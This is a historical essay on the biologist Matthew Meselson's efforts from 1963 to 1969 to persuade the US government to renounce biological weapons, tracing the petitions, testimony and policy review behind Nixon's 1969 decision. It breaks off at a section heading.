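# Matthew Meselson and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1963–1970

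## US biological weapons in the 1960s and Meselson's summer at the arms control agency

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard University, became known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself. From 1963 he also worked to persuade the US government to give up biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate", and in February 1970 he added toxins. He asked no other government for anything in return. Over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the country destroyed its whole stockpile and kept only research on defence.

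Sources disagree about how much Nixon's decisions owed to Meselson. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson at the age of 94, opens by claiming that Nixon ended military work on toxins "because of one man". Historians have spread the credit more widely. The Virtual Biosecurity Center (2013), summarising a National Defense University case study, attributed the decision of November 1969 to a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Both claims could be true, since the first concerns toxins and the second concerns the larger decision three months earlier. Meselson's own recollections are vivid but unreliable on dates and details, so any account has to rely mainly on letters and memoranda from the time.

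### The weapons and the doctrine

A biological weapon, which many officials of the 1960s called a germ weapon, spreads living microorganisms to cause disease in people, animals or crops. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism, such as snake venom or the poison that causes botulism. Toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, and a chemist could in principle make them without the organism, so it was debatable whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. An incapacitating agent is meant to disable people temporarily rather than kill them. Some are germs and others are chemicals, and officials of the time often stretched the term to include tear gas.

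The US Army's Chemical Corps ran the American programme at three main sites, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). Fort Detrick in Maryland did the research and development, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah held the open-air tests, and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the agents and filled the munitions. By the late 1960s, Tucker and Mahan report, the US arsenal held two types of lethal agent for use against people, three types of incapacitating agent and two types of weapon against crops. In a doctoral dissertation on the programme, Vogel found that prominent civilian microbiologists had organised the wartime research at Fort Detrick and that their influence with the military lasted into the Cold War.

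Combined US spending on chemical and biological weapons research had begun to rise sharply shortly before Meselson arrived in Washington. According to a Wall Street Journal article of 16 August 1963, which Meselson (1966) and his colleagues later circulated, this spending was $6.5 million in 1950, started to climb around 1960, passed $100 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1963, and was $114.5 million for the following year.

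The official reason for having the weapons was deterrence. An enemy considering germs or gas against American forces would have to expect the same in return, and the United States needed the munitions, the training and the evident will to use them to make that threat believable. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, presents this reasoning with some sympathy and thinks the weapons gave commanders a useful step between conventional and nuclear war. But the doctrine allowed more than retaliation in kind. President Eisenhower had changed the policy so that commanders could consider using chemical and biological weapons in a general war if the president approved. Officials still described "no first use" as the declared American position well into the 1960s, and nobody in authority publicly explained how the two were compatible.

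International law offered little help. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It does not forbid a country to develop, make or store them. The American delegation at Geneva had proposed the ban on gas, and the Polish delegation had suggested extending it to bacteria. The US Senate then sent the treaty back to committee in 1926 without consenting to ratification. Forty years later the Protocol bound Britain, France, West Germany, China and the Soviet Union, while the United States and Japan had signed it and never ratified. (The State Department's Office of the Historian has written that the United States had not signed, which is a mistake.)

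### The summer of 1963

Meselson says he came to the subject by accident. His friend Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, sat on the General Advisory Committee of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which President Kennedy had set up in 1961. The agency was looking for ideas and hired six academics for the summer of 1963, including Meselson, whom Doty had nominated. Meselson's laboratory was running well without him, he was unmarried, and a friend had a fine house in Georgetown.

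ACDA told Meselson to work on the control of nuclear weapons in the European theatre, about which he knew nothing. He asked his superior, the Cornell chemist Franklin Long, if he could look at chemical and biological weapons instead, since he was trained as a chemist and biologist. Long, who was about to leave for Moscow to negotiate the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, told him he could do as he liked. Long also gave him a safe full of documents that an earlier recruit, who had since died, had collected. After reading them, Meselson asked the CIA what other countries were doing and learned that the agency had suspicions but very little hard knowledge.

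After that he went to Fort Detrick to see what his own country was doing. A colonel who had once taught at Harvard Medical School showed him round. They came to a building about seven storeys high whose windows turned out to be false. Meselson asked what went on inside, and the colonel said the staff made anthrax spores there. When Meselson asked why, the colonel replied that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons for strategic use, meaning attacks on an enemy's homeland rather than on troops in the field.

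The colonel evidently meant this as a recommendation, but Meselson drew the opposite conclusion. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had a strong interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. A cheap strategic weapon would be worth far more to other countries, and by developing one the United States was showing them that it could be done.

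Part of this account can be checked against the online Meselson CBW Archive, a Harvard collection of his papers on chemical and biological weapons, which lists him as working full-time in ACDA's Science and Technology Branch throughout that summer. A letter he wrote a few weeks later is better evidence. On 14 October 1963, back at Harvard, Meselson (1963) asked Congressman Robert Kastenmeier of Wisconsin for background material and explained why he wanted it. He was convinced that biological weapons, at least, could become cheap enough for very many nations that then had no means of mass destruction. Whatever large countries might gain on the battlefield, he thought the arrival of "radically cheap weapons" would in the long run work almost wholly against them, and he worried that American planners were giving too much attention to battlefield uses and too little to this danger.

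So Meselson was already making this argument in 1963, rather than working it out later and attributing it to his younger self. The letter does not mention Fort Detrick or the colonel, but this is only weak evidence against his account, since he would have had good reason to leave a visit to a secret building out of ordinary correspondence with a congressman's office. His word is the only evidence for the conversation itself. He also recalls realising that summer that only President Johnson could stop the programme, which must be wrong, because Kennedy was president until 22 November.

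### Foster, Bundy and the German request

Meselson wrote papers inside ACDA urging the agency to take up the matter. By his account, the director, William Foster, thought it was a job for the White House and wrote to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who, as a Harvard dean, had hired Meselson. Bundy replied that his staff were too busy and that ACDA should do it. Little happened until the West German defence minister asked for "release authority" over American chemical weapons stored in Germany, meaning the right to decide on their use. The request went to the Committee of Principals, the cabinet-level group that included the secretaries of State and Defense, and Meselson says people suddenly wanted to read his papers.

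There was such a request, but it was for chemical weapons. Heinzle, Gürtler and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed*, report from declassified files that the minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, secretly asked the United States in 1963 to supply them to his government. The Pentagon was willing at first, but the State Department had serious reservations. In 1966 Washington decided against the transfer, while leaving open the possibility of providing such weapons to allies once a war had begun.

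The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1963), a secret memorandum that Foster sent to the Committee of Principals on 29 October, also concerns supplying munitions, which NATO's supreme commander in Europe wanted for retaliation. Foster objected that the transfer would make the United States the first to spread weapons of "mass destruction" to other countries, and would arm a country that had promised in 1954 not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons. He asked the committee to put off any decision on the transfer until a panel reporting to the National Security Council had reappraised the usefulness of chemical and biological weapons and the policy on using them. The panel would have members from State, Defense, ACDA, the CIA and the offices of the president's security and science advisers.

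This supports much of what Meselson remembers. The German question brought the subject to cabinet level, and Foster used it to argue for a general review, which he wanted close to the White House. It is harder to say whether Meselson's papers influenced any of this. Foster did not name him, but he mentioned that he had already recommended a "major re-evaluation" to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, on 11 September, and the date would fit a paper Meselson had written over the summer. But Rusk himself had asked ACDA to study whether the United States could couple a ban on biological weapons with an international programme in biology and medicine, so the interest did not all come from below. Foster's case also rested on precedent and the spread of weapons to an ally, and did not include Meselson's own point about cheapness.

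Foster also thought it premature to consider a ban on biological weapons before the reappraisal. He wanted the two kinds of weapon reviewed together because they were so hard to tell apart, politically and technically.

The studies began in November. In *Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a paper that ACDA's deputy director circulated in 1966, Fisher confirms that Bundy asked ACDA to examine the arms control side of the question. Meselson's account, in which Bundy simply handed the job back to the agency, is too simple. The paper also shows that Bundy gave State and Defense their own shares of the work under the same directive, and that the State Department had itself proposed a review of the whole field on 15 November. Meselson places Foster's handling of the German request after Bundy's reply, but Foster was already dealing with it in October, before these studies started. Meselson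 may be thinking of an earlier exchange between Foster and Bundy, or he may have combined two episodes.

The studies produced drafts but no policy. The Defense Department circulated one in December 1964 and the State Department another in May 1965. Adrian Fisher complained that neither paid enough attention to the spread of the weapons, of which he saw worrying signs in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. ACDA's own paper started from the premise that their spread to new countries was against the national interest. The agency had come to think as Meselson did, whether or not he was the reason. Its proposals were still modest, and nobody there was proposing in 1966 that the country give up its own biological weapons. Under the proposals, the United States would not help others acquire lethal chemical or biological weapons. It would keep to no first use of lethal agents, but not of agents that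 caused only temporary incapacitation. It would wait to seek a treaty against the spread of these weapons until a nuclear one was in place, and would wait to seek agreements to eliminate them until there were adequate means of verification.

### The petition to President Johnson

Meselson was by then working mostly from outside government. In reply to his letter of October 1963, Kastenmeier's assistant, Mirel (1963), told him that the office had already sent its spare material to another enquirer, a doctor in Boston, but that he was welcome to come and look through the rest. Meselson still kept up his contacts. The index of his letters in the Meselson CBW Archive's *1964* lists a May 1964 letter to the President's Science Advisory Committee on steps ACDA might take to minimise the use of biology in war.

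The Vietnam War drew public attention to the subject. American forces were using tear gas to drive Viet Cong fighters out of bunkers before bombing raids, and were spraying herbicides on crops. In January 1966 Meselson joined 29 scientists in protesting both. He said at the press conference that the effects of biological weapons were so unpredictable that "we must assume that all are potentially lethal", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Scientists Attack Use of Chemical*.

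That summer he and the Harvard biochemist John Edsall organised a larger effort, a petition. Meselson set out the plan in a letter to Doty on 30 August. Doty would send the text to Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, at the start of September. Two weeks later the organisers would circulate it widely, chiefly through the Federation of American Scientists, and tell the press. The first signers included the physicist Freeman Dyson and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (Kramer, 1966) reported more than 5,000 signatures by December.

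The petition repeated the warning that these weapons could become far cheaper and easier to produce than nuclear ones. Its other main argument, which concerned Vietnam, was that possible agents range continuously from the mildly disabling to the highly lethal, so no line between them would hold for long, and using any one would weaken the barriers to using the rest. The scientists asked Johnson to order a White House study of policy, to stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. A covering letter added that the country should join the Geneva Protocol, since it had voted in December 1966 for a United Nations resolution inviting all states to do so. The 5,000 petitioners did not ask the president to destroy any stocks, as Nixon later did with biological weapons.

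Four scientists delivered the petition on 14 February 1967. The Meselson CBW Archive's *CBW Writings* names them as Doty, Edsall, Meselson and the microbiologist Irwin Gunsalus. Seventeen Nobel laureates had signed the petition. Hornig and Fisher received the delegation at 11 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. Hornig had written to President Johnson that the group had given the problem "a great deal of responsible thought" and that this was not simply an attack on the war in disguise. He advised a public statement of no first use that exempted riot gases and herbicides.

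Hornig had tried something like this before. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1966) passed on the Science Advisory Committee's recommendation that Johnson announce a policy of no first use of biological weapons. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Nicholas Katzenbach at the State Department agreed to a statement. But the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, objected, and McNamara preferred not to press the matter without a clear and urgent reason.

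The Office of the Historian attributes the main difficulty of these years to Vietnam, where American aircraft were dropping tear gas and herbicides, so officials could hardly promise not to use such weapons first. That explains the trouble over chemical weapons, but it explains less about December 1966, when the Joint Chiefs resisted even though the science advisers had confined themselves to biological weapons, which were not at issue in Vietnam. Johnson marked neither of the two options at the end of Hornig's February memorandum, which were to acknowledge the petition and say that the matter was under study, or to clear a no-first-use statement with McNamara and Katzenbach.

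## Meselson's argument against biological weapons and the objections to it

President Johnson left office in January 1969 without declaring a policy, and Meselson took his case to Congress and the new administration. Most of his argument is in two texts from that year. The first is his testimony to a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 April. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed portions of the hearing, revised by Meselson and the editors, in January 1970 as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. The second is *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, a paper he wrote in September for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The archive's copy is unsigned and undated, but a White House memorandum of February 1970 identifies it as Meselson's.

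The opposing case comes from the policy review Nixon had ordered in May. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy spoke for the Joint Chiefs at a meeting that Kissinger chaired on 30 October, and the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records his remarks and the other officials' replies. The review's final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists the arguments for and against each option. Vannoy addressed the same issues as Meselson, though he was not replying to him.

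Meselson's argument rests on four premises. American nuclear forces already served any purpose that lethal biological weapons could serve for the country. The effects of such weapons were too uncertain to rely on and might persist after the attack or spread beyond its target. The weapons could give poorer states a cheap strategic weapon, so the main American interest was in ensuring that nobody had them. American work on biological weapons encouraged other countries to pursue them, while a binding promise to renounce them would help to restrain those countries.

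### Deterrence

At the hearing, the committee chairman, J. William Fulbright, asked whether the Soviet Union could destroy the United States by exploding anthrax over its cities. Meselson thought this would be even more foolhardy than a nuclear attack. Disease takes days to incubate and does not damage missiles, so the United States could still launch its full arsenal. An American germ attack would likewise leave Soviet missiles intact. Germ weapons might deter a nuclear attack by threatening the enemy's population, but nuclear forces already posed that threat. The September paper therefore concluded that the country "would lose nothing" by giving up the option to use lethal germs first.

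Senator Stuart Symington asked how anyone would know who had fired a germ missile from a submarine. Meselson admitted that he did not know, but said the attacker could not count on staying hidden and would risk retaliation from an undamaged nuclear arsenal. Symington then raised smaller attacks, such as one on Berlin or on crops, and Meselson agreed that these were more realistic. His first premise was weakest here, because a president might well hesitate to answer a ruined wheat harvest with hydrogen bombs, and a germ arsenal might seem to offer a more proportionate reply.

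The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep that reply available as a deterrent. Vannoy added that a strict nuclear arms control agreement might one day leave the country facing a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. This was a fair objection to an argument that relied so heavily on nuclear weapons. But it would have mattered only if an agreement removed nearly all of them, and the strategic arms talks that opened that November did not aim to do that.

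Retaliating with germs also had practical problems. Kissinger said at the October meeting that it would take time to detect the attack, more time to deliver the counterattack, and still more for the disease to develop. The National Security Council staff concluded in a summary that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The United States also had little to retaliate with, so its biological weapons were hardly what deterred a germ attack in 1969. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group counted eight aircraft spray devices in the inventory and no missiles able to deliver biological agents, and Vannoy himself told the meeting that there were no militarily significant quantities of lethal agent.

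The Joint Chiefs argued more convincingly that a country that dismantled its production plant and delivery systems could not rebuild them within the warning it was likely to get. Ronald Spiers of the State Department estimated that rebuilding from scratch would take two to three years. Keeping the capability was a cheap hedge against technological surprise. The whole biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, of which replenishing the stocks took only $1.5 million.

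The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, a briefing for the October meeting, replied that the country could return to production quickly if it kept a research base and the existing plant in readiness. That was true only while the plant at Pine Bluff stayed ready, which a thorough renunciation would rule out. Another State Department official, Richard Pedersen, wondered whether drug factories could do the work in wartime. Vannoy conceded that they might shorten the delay, but he thought the packaging and delivery systems would be as hard to develop as the germs. Vannoy had the stronger argument about rebuilding. But a slow return to production matters only if the country would need the weapons, so the dispute still depends on the first premise. Meselson thought the program's low price left out its greatest harm,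 which was that it encouraged everyone else to pursue such weapons.

### Uncertain effects

Meselson told the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. The result depended on the weather, on how well the germs survived in the air, and on the resistance of the people who inhaled them, which varied greatly and which scientists understood poorly. An attack intended to kill might kill very few people. He also said that an attack intended only to disable might kill many, and gave the example of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a virus that mosquitoes normally carry. The Army classed it as incapacitating because it killed fewer than 2% of those who fell ill, but nobody could be confident that the death rate would stay that low if people inhaled the virus from a cloud.

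He also feared that an outbreak might spread beyond the target. Although armies preferred diseases that did not pass from person to person, a large attack would expose people, birds, rodents and insects in ways that never occur in nature, and the germs might become more contagious or virulent as a result. He therefore called even the field testing of live weapons a menace to the human species. This was a strong claim, given that he himself said nobody could evaluate the risk with confidence.

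The military had test results and interpreted them differently. According to a footnote in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report, the agents needed large safety zones but were controllable in anything short of a strategic attack. At the October meeting, Vannoy said that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency cited American experiments suggesting that they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, replied that there were few data on how they would perform even in an attack on an island.

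Both sides could have been right. A weapon that would probably kill a great many people in a city may still be of little use to a commander who has to know how many enemy soldiers will be ill on a given morning.

### A cheap weapon for poorer states

In September Meselson argued that states could use biological weapons to get around the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many countries had signed the year before but which was not yet in force. Even if the treaty succeeded, a state without nuclear weapons could still threaten a large city with germs, more simply and at much lower cost. He wrote that many such states had this ability but none was thought to have used it.

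Meselson had made this argument in 1963, and by 1969 officials hardly disputed it. When Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone present, including Vannoy, agreed that they could. According to the review's report, even a state with limited modern industry could develop a crude capability.

The claims that the weapons were useless to America and dangerous in other hands are largely consistent, because countries differed in what weapons they already had. The United States could destroy any enemy's cities with weapons it trusted, so an unreliable second means of doing so added nothing. But a state that had no way to destroy cities would gain a great deal from even an unreliable one. When Senator Clifford Case asked whether germs might give a country without nuclear weapons some check against attack, Meselson said yes.

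Some of the tension remains, because a poor country would also be taking a risk if it based its strategy on a weapon that might not work. Meselson thought that enough research could probably solve the problem of germs dying in the air, though he expected the effects on people to stay unpredictable. The United States was the country best placed to do that research. His second and third premises therefore depend on the fourth, because biological weapons would become a serious threat in many hands mainly if a rich country first made them practical.

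The Joint Chiefs could have drawn the opposite lesson, that a country needs its own biological weapons if many others might have them. But as Symington's question about the unknown attacker suggests, a country cannot retaliate with any weapon unless it knows who attacked it. The National Security Council staff thought the United States could do little against a clandestine attack beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

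### Example, promise and verification

Meselson believed that the United States was making biological weapons more attractive by working on them. The September paper lists Fort Detrick, Dugway, the tests in the South Pacific and the large plant at Pine Bluff as things that might have made other countries unsure of American intentions. A treaty would remove more of that doubt than statements about current policy, which could change with each president. He had also given the senators a domestic reason, which was that as long as first use remained open, officials would keep proposing it, and a president in a crisis might receive a plan for a germ attack that he had never had time to think about.

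Meselson had little evidence that the American example was spreading biological weapons. The United States had been working on them since the Second World War, and by his own account no country without nuclear weapons had yet followed. He was predicting what would happen if the barriers weakened.

Vannoy objected that without inspectors on the ground, the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country was producing biological weapons, and Edward Proctor of the CIA agreed. The problem was immediate because Britain had proposed a draft treaty in July that banned producing and possessing these weapons. The draft provided for the investigation of complaints but not for routine inspection. The review's report warned that accepting one unverifiable ban would make others harder to refuse.

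Meselson answered in April by looking for a policy that was "proof against whatever other countries are doing". A promise not to use the weapons first met this test, since a country that made it could still retaliate if an enemy used them. A ban on possession does not, because it could leave an honest country without weapons against a cheat that had them. The case for a ban therefore depends on the first premise. If nuclear forces deter a germ attack, a hidden Soviet stockpile is alarming but does not give the United States a reason to build its own. The review's report supported the British draft with similar reasoning, arguing that once the United States had limited itself to research, it would be no less safe inside the treaty than outside.

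### Incapacitating agents

The September paper considers incapacitating germs separately because the nuclear argument does not apply to them. Nuclear weapons are no substitute for agents meant to sicken troops rather than kill them. Meselson conceded that these agents might have a military use. If unprotected enemy troops had trapped a large American force, spreading such germs around the front and the enemy's rear might slow the enemy's advance long enough to reinforce or evacuate the Americans.

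The Joint Chiefs had a more aggressive use in mind. Vannoy described attacking an island with an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days, lasting a week or ten days. When Kissinger asked whether it might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy acknowledged that there would be some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick. The review's report also includes the argument that capturing a place this way might be more humane than using conventional weapons.

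Meselson opposed keeping the option partly because its effects were so uncertain. But he put more weight on the petition's argument that no distinction between these agents and lethal ones would last. The same plants and munitions served for both, and the Geneva Protocol did not distinguish between them. Keeping a weapon for one desperate situation would require the United States to weaken the rule that kept lethal germs out of other countries' arsenals. The National Security Council staff thought the military benefit was even narrower. They expected a significant advantage only from striking first at an unprepared opponent who could not escalate.

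### What the September paper recommended

The September paper argued for joining the Geneva Protocol. The archive's copy has no list of recommendations, but each part of its discussion of biological weapons ends in favour of a treaty commitment not to use them first. The paper states explicitly that this would require little. The Protocol banned only use, and allowed even that in reprisal, so the Senate could have ratified it without closing any laboratories or destroying any bombs.

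Nixon's renunciation went much further. He sent the Protocol to the Senate, as Meselson wished, but he also gave up the stocks, and with them the ability to retaliate in kind. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he also associated the United States with the British draft.

Meselson's own opinion was closer to this than his paper suggests. In April he had told Fulbright that he did not "see any sense" in the United States stockpiling biological weapons, but he chose to ask for less. The clearest early proposal for a one-sided ban in Kissinger's file is in a letter of 25 August from Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, about a meeting that Meselson and Doty had chaired in July. At that meeting James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested that the country renounce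 the use, manufacture and stockpiling of biological weapons, and even research on them, while keeping the right to answer a germ attack by any other means.

### The treaty of 1972 and the Soviet programme

Later events severely tested the fourth premise. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological and toxin weapons but allows work on defence. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

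The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed tainted meat, an explanation Meselson considered plausible for some years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible, and an expedition led by Meselson later showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

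On one reading, the Joint Chiefs were right. The United States gave up its weapons, joined a treaty without any way to verify compliance, and for nearly two decades faced the unmatched Soviet force that Vannoy had warned of. Neither the American example nor the treaty restrained the Soviet Union, the most important rival. Smaller countries cheated too. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 and had filled bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin by the 1991 Gulf War.

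The other reading starts from Meselson's actual claim. He was mainly concerned about countries without nuclear weapons, and few of them are known to have built germ arsenals. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and had grown alongside the American one, so American weapons had not prevented it either. Soviet officials may also never have believed that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he was convinced only after he toured the American sites in December 1991. If other officials thought as he did, the American example failed because they did not know it was real, which supports inspection and openness more than keeping the weapons.

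The Soviet record refutes any strong form of the fourth premise, that renouncing the weapons and signing a treaty are enough to restrain a determined rival. It weakens the first premise much less, because even when the Soviet Union had a large germ arsenal and the United States had none, American nuclear forces gave Moscow strong reason not to use it. The effect on other countries is harder to judge, since a government may forgo such weapons because of the treaty, because it doubts they would work, or because it never wanted them.

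## How the decision of November 1969 was made

Meselson's advice could have been decisive in three ways. Without it, Nixon might have kept biological weapons, given up less (perhaps only the first use of lethal germs), or made the same decision years later. An adviser may well change the scope of a decision without changing its direction or timing. Meselson had several ways to reach the White House in 1969, but officials were also moving towards renunciation for their own reasons.

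### Meselson and Kissinger

Meselson told Statecraft that his friendship with Kissinger mattered more than any of his work at ACDA. Both men taught at Harvard, where Kissinger's office was next door to the biology laboratories. From 1966 Meselson belonged to an arms control seminar that Kissinger ran one evening a month. At a meeting in Europe of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed disarmament, he drove Kissinger around because Kissinger had no car.

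By Meselson's account, he and Kissinger then met by chance at Boston airport, after Nixon had chosen Kissinger as his adviser but before he took office. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) treats this meeting as the turning point. In its version, Nixon asks Kissinger to explore the matter, Kissinger runs into Meselson, and the National Security Council then agrees that the weapons are unnecessary. This version leaves out nearly everyone else involved. It also wrongly says that Meselson's petition opposed any future development of biological warfare.

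A letter from the time makes the friendship look less close. The day after Nixon's announcement, Meselson wrote to Kissinger about a report in the New York Times that had called them close friends and neighbours. He said he would be glad if it were true, "but I don't even know where you lived in Cambridge". He was apologising for any embarrassment the report had caused in the White House, so he may have been playing the friendship down. Either way, he clearly had access to Kissinger, whom he addressed as "Dear Henry" and who had taken his telephone call the evening before.

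Meselson also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. He recalls that Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later told him it had made a big impression. The index of letters in the Meselson CBW Archive's *1969* lists a note of thanks from Kissinger dated 23 June, which confirms the gift, but only Meselson's memory supports the rest of the account. The novel can hardly have started the policy review, which Nixon had ordered almost four weeks before Kissinger wrote his thanks.

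### Laird's request and the review

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for the review in a memorandum to Kissinger on 30 April 1969, urging that the National Security Council study the chemical and biological programmes at once. He expected the administration to face growing criticism and cited the inquiries of Congressman Richard McCarthy and Senator Fulbright. Meselson was testifying to Fulbright's committee that same day, so his testimony cannot have prompted Laird's memorandum, although the committee's inquiry did.

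The next steps are documented in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection compiled for the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. Morton Halperin of Kissinger's staff supported an early study on 7 May, and two days later Kissinger told Laird that he shared his concern. On 28 May Kissinger ordered the review in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). The State and Defense departments, the CIA, ACDA and the president's science adviser were to examine the threat, the usefulness of the weapons, the distinction between lethal and non-lethal agents, and the case for ratifying the Geneva Protocol.

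Laird's request mattered all the more because Nixon rarely dealt with arms control himself. According to the State Department's *Note on Sources*, he usually left it to the departments but made an exception for chemical and biological weapons, among other subjects. In the review, the National Security Council staff concluded that the country had no coherent policy that made clear what its chemical and biological programmes were for.

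Laird closely supervised the Pentagon's part in the study. In a handwritten note, which the State Department dates to August, he reminded an assistant secretary that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it". He wanted to see the papers on the main issues as his staff wrote them. The Pentagon fell behind anyway, and Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October. The delay reflected disagreement within the department, where Tucker and Mahan describe different offices producing conflicting papers. They also report that Laird halted the production of biological agents before the president had made a decision. By then the Joint Chiefs were defending a capability that Laird, their civilian superior, had begun to close down.

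### The July conference and the September paper

On 25 July, while the review was under way, Meselson and Doty held their conference at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' house in Massachusetts. The 29 participants included the biologists James Watson and Salvador Luria, several international lawyers, an ACDA lawyer and Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff.

Slater's letter to Kissinger a month later shows what they discussed. Much of it concerns tear gas in Vietnam, which the group thought was giving American forces a temporary advantage but making gas warfare normal. The group accepted that a limited stock of lethal chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had one. They saw no such reason to keep biological weapons, which they thought added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. Slater then passed on the proposal for a one-sided ban, which he credited to Wiggins,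 not Meselson. He enclosed Meselson's Senate testimony as "a very lucid presentation on the subject".

The idea of renouncing the weapons outright thus reached Kissinger through a meeting that Meselson had helped to organise, but under another man's name. Kissinger's reply of 10 September was polite but noncommittal. He did not take up the group's other main suggestion, a commission to help educate the public before the administration announced a policy.

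Guhin, a staff member who had heard Meselson's case in person, was probably a better channel for it than the chance meeting at the airport. Five days after the conference he wrote to Meselson about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol, according to the index of the Meselson CBW Archive, and Meselson planned to visit Washington in late September. The archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* records that Meselson's paper ran to 13 pages and circulated privately. Guhin then briefed Kissinger for the October meeting of officials and attended the November meeting of the National Security Council, where Nixon took up the question. No known document records how much of Meselson's case Guhin used. The paper asked only that the United States join the Protocol, so it cannot explain why Nixon gave up the stocks as well.

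### The science advisers

Meselson had a more formal role on a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) chaired by the physician Ivan Bennett. That summer the committee completed a study of chemical and biological weapons. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, summarised its findings for Kissinger on 22 October and said he agreed with them. According to Wampler's account of the memorandum, the committee wanted the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stocks and build no new ones. DuBridge added that if Nixon agreed, he should publicise the decision widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical.

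This was almost exactly what Nixon announced about biological weapons five weeks later. In 1966 the committee had asked President Johnson only for a promise of no first use, so its advice had become much bolder in three years. If Meselson affected the scope of the decision, he most likely did so through this recommendation, which reached Kissinger with the science adviser's support. But Bennett, Meselson and the other panel members all worked on the study, and the summary of DuBridge's memorandum does not separate their contributions.

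### From eleven issues to four options

Kissinger's Review Group of senior officials met on 30 October and sent the draft report back for rewriting. According to a meeting summary released by the Nixon Library (2019), the officials wanted the report's eleven issues sorted into three groups: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol, including the problem of tear gas and herbicides. They also asked for a clearer line between offensive and defensive research. Sorting the issues this way made renunciation easier, because Nixon could now decide about biological weapons without first settling the much harder arguments over nerve gas in Germany and tear gas in Vietnam.

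Kissinger then wrote a shorter paper of his own for the president, which Mauroni reprints. In a covering memorandum of 17 November he told Nixon that he need read only this paper and his talking points. On biological weapons it offered four options:

1. keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons;
2. keep only incapacitating weapons;
3. keep only research, both offensive and defensive;
4. keep only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise.

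Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth option, and Kissinger recommended it. The paper's case was based on nuclear deterrence and the weapons' uncertain effects, and it added that most countries would consider the first use of incapacitating germs illegal. Meselson had made the points about deterrence and uncertainty, but they also came up at the July conference and in the government's own report. His more distinctive argument about cheap weapons does not appear in the paper's section on biological weapons.

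On the same day, Ronald Spiers advised the secretary of state, William Rogers, to support Laird's position. The State and Defense departments, which might have opposed each other on the question, were now in agreement.

The National Security Council met in the Cabinet Room on the afternoon of 18 November. Nixon opened by calling chemical and biological warfare "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". After the CIA director's briefing on the Soviet Union, Nixon said he hoped they knew more about American weapons. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began by defending chemical weapons. He argued that countries had used gas only against enemies that could not reply with it, and that American forces therefore needed a modest stock, much of it close to the front. According to Tucker and Mahan, he gave way on biological weapons. He had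 little to gain by holding out, because Laird opposed him and the council was still discussing the chemical stocks, which mattered more to the military.

### The announcement and the secret order

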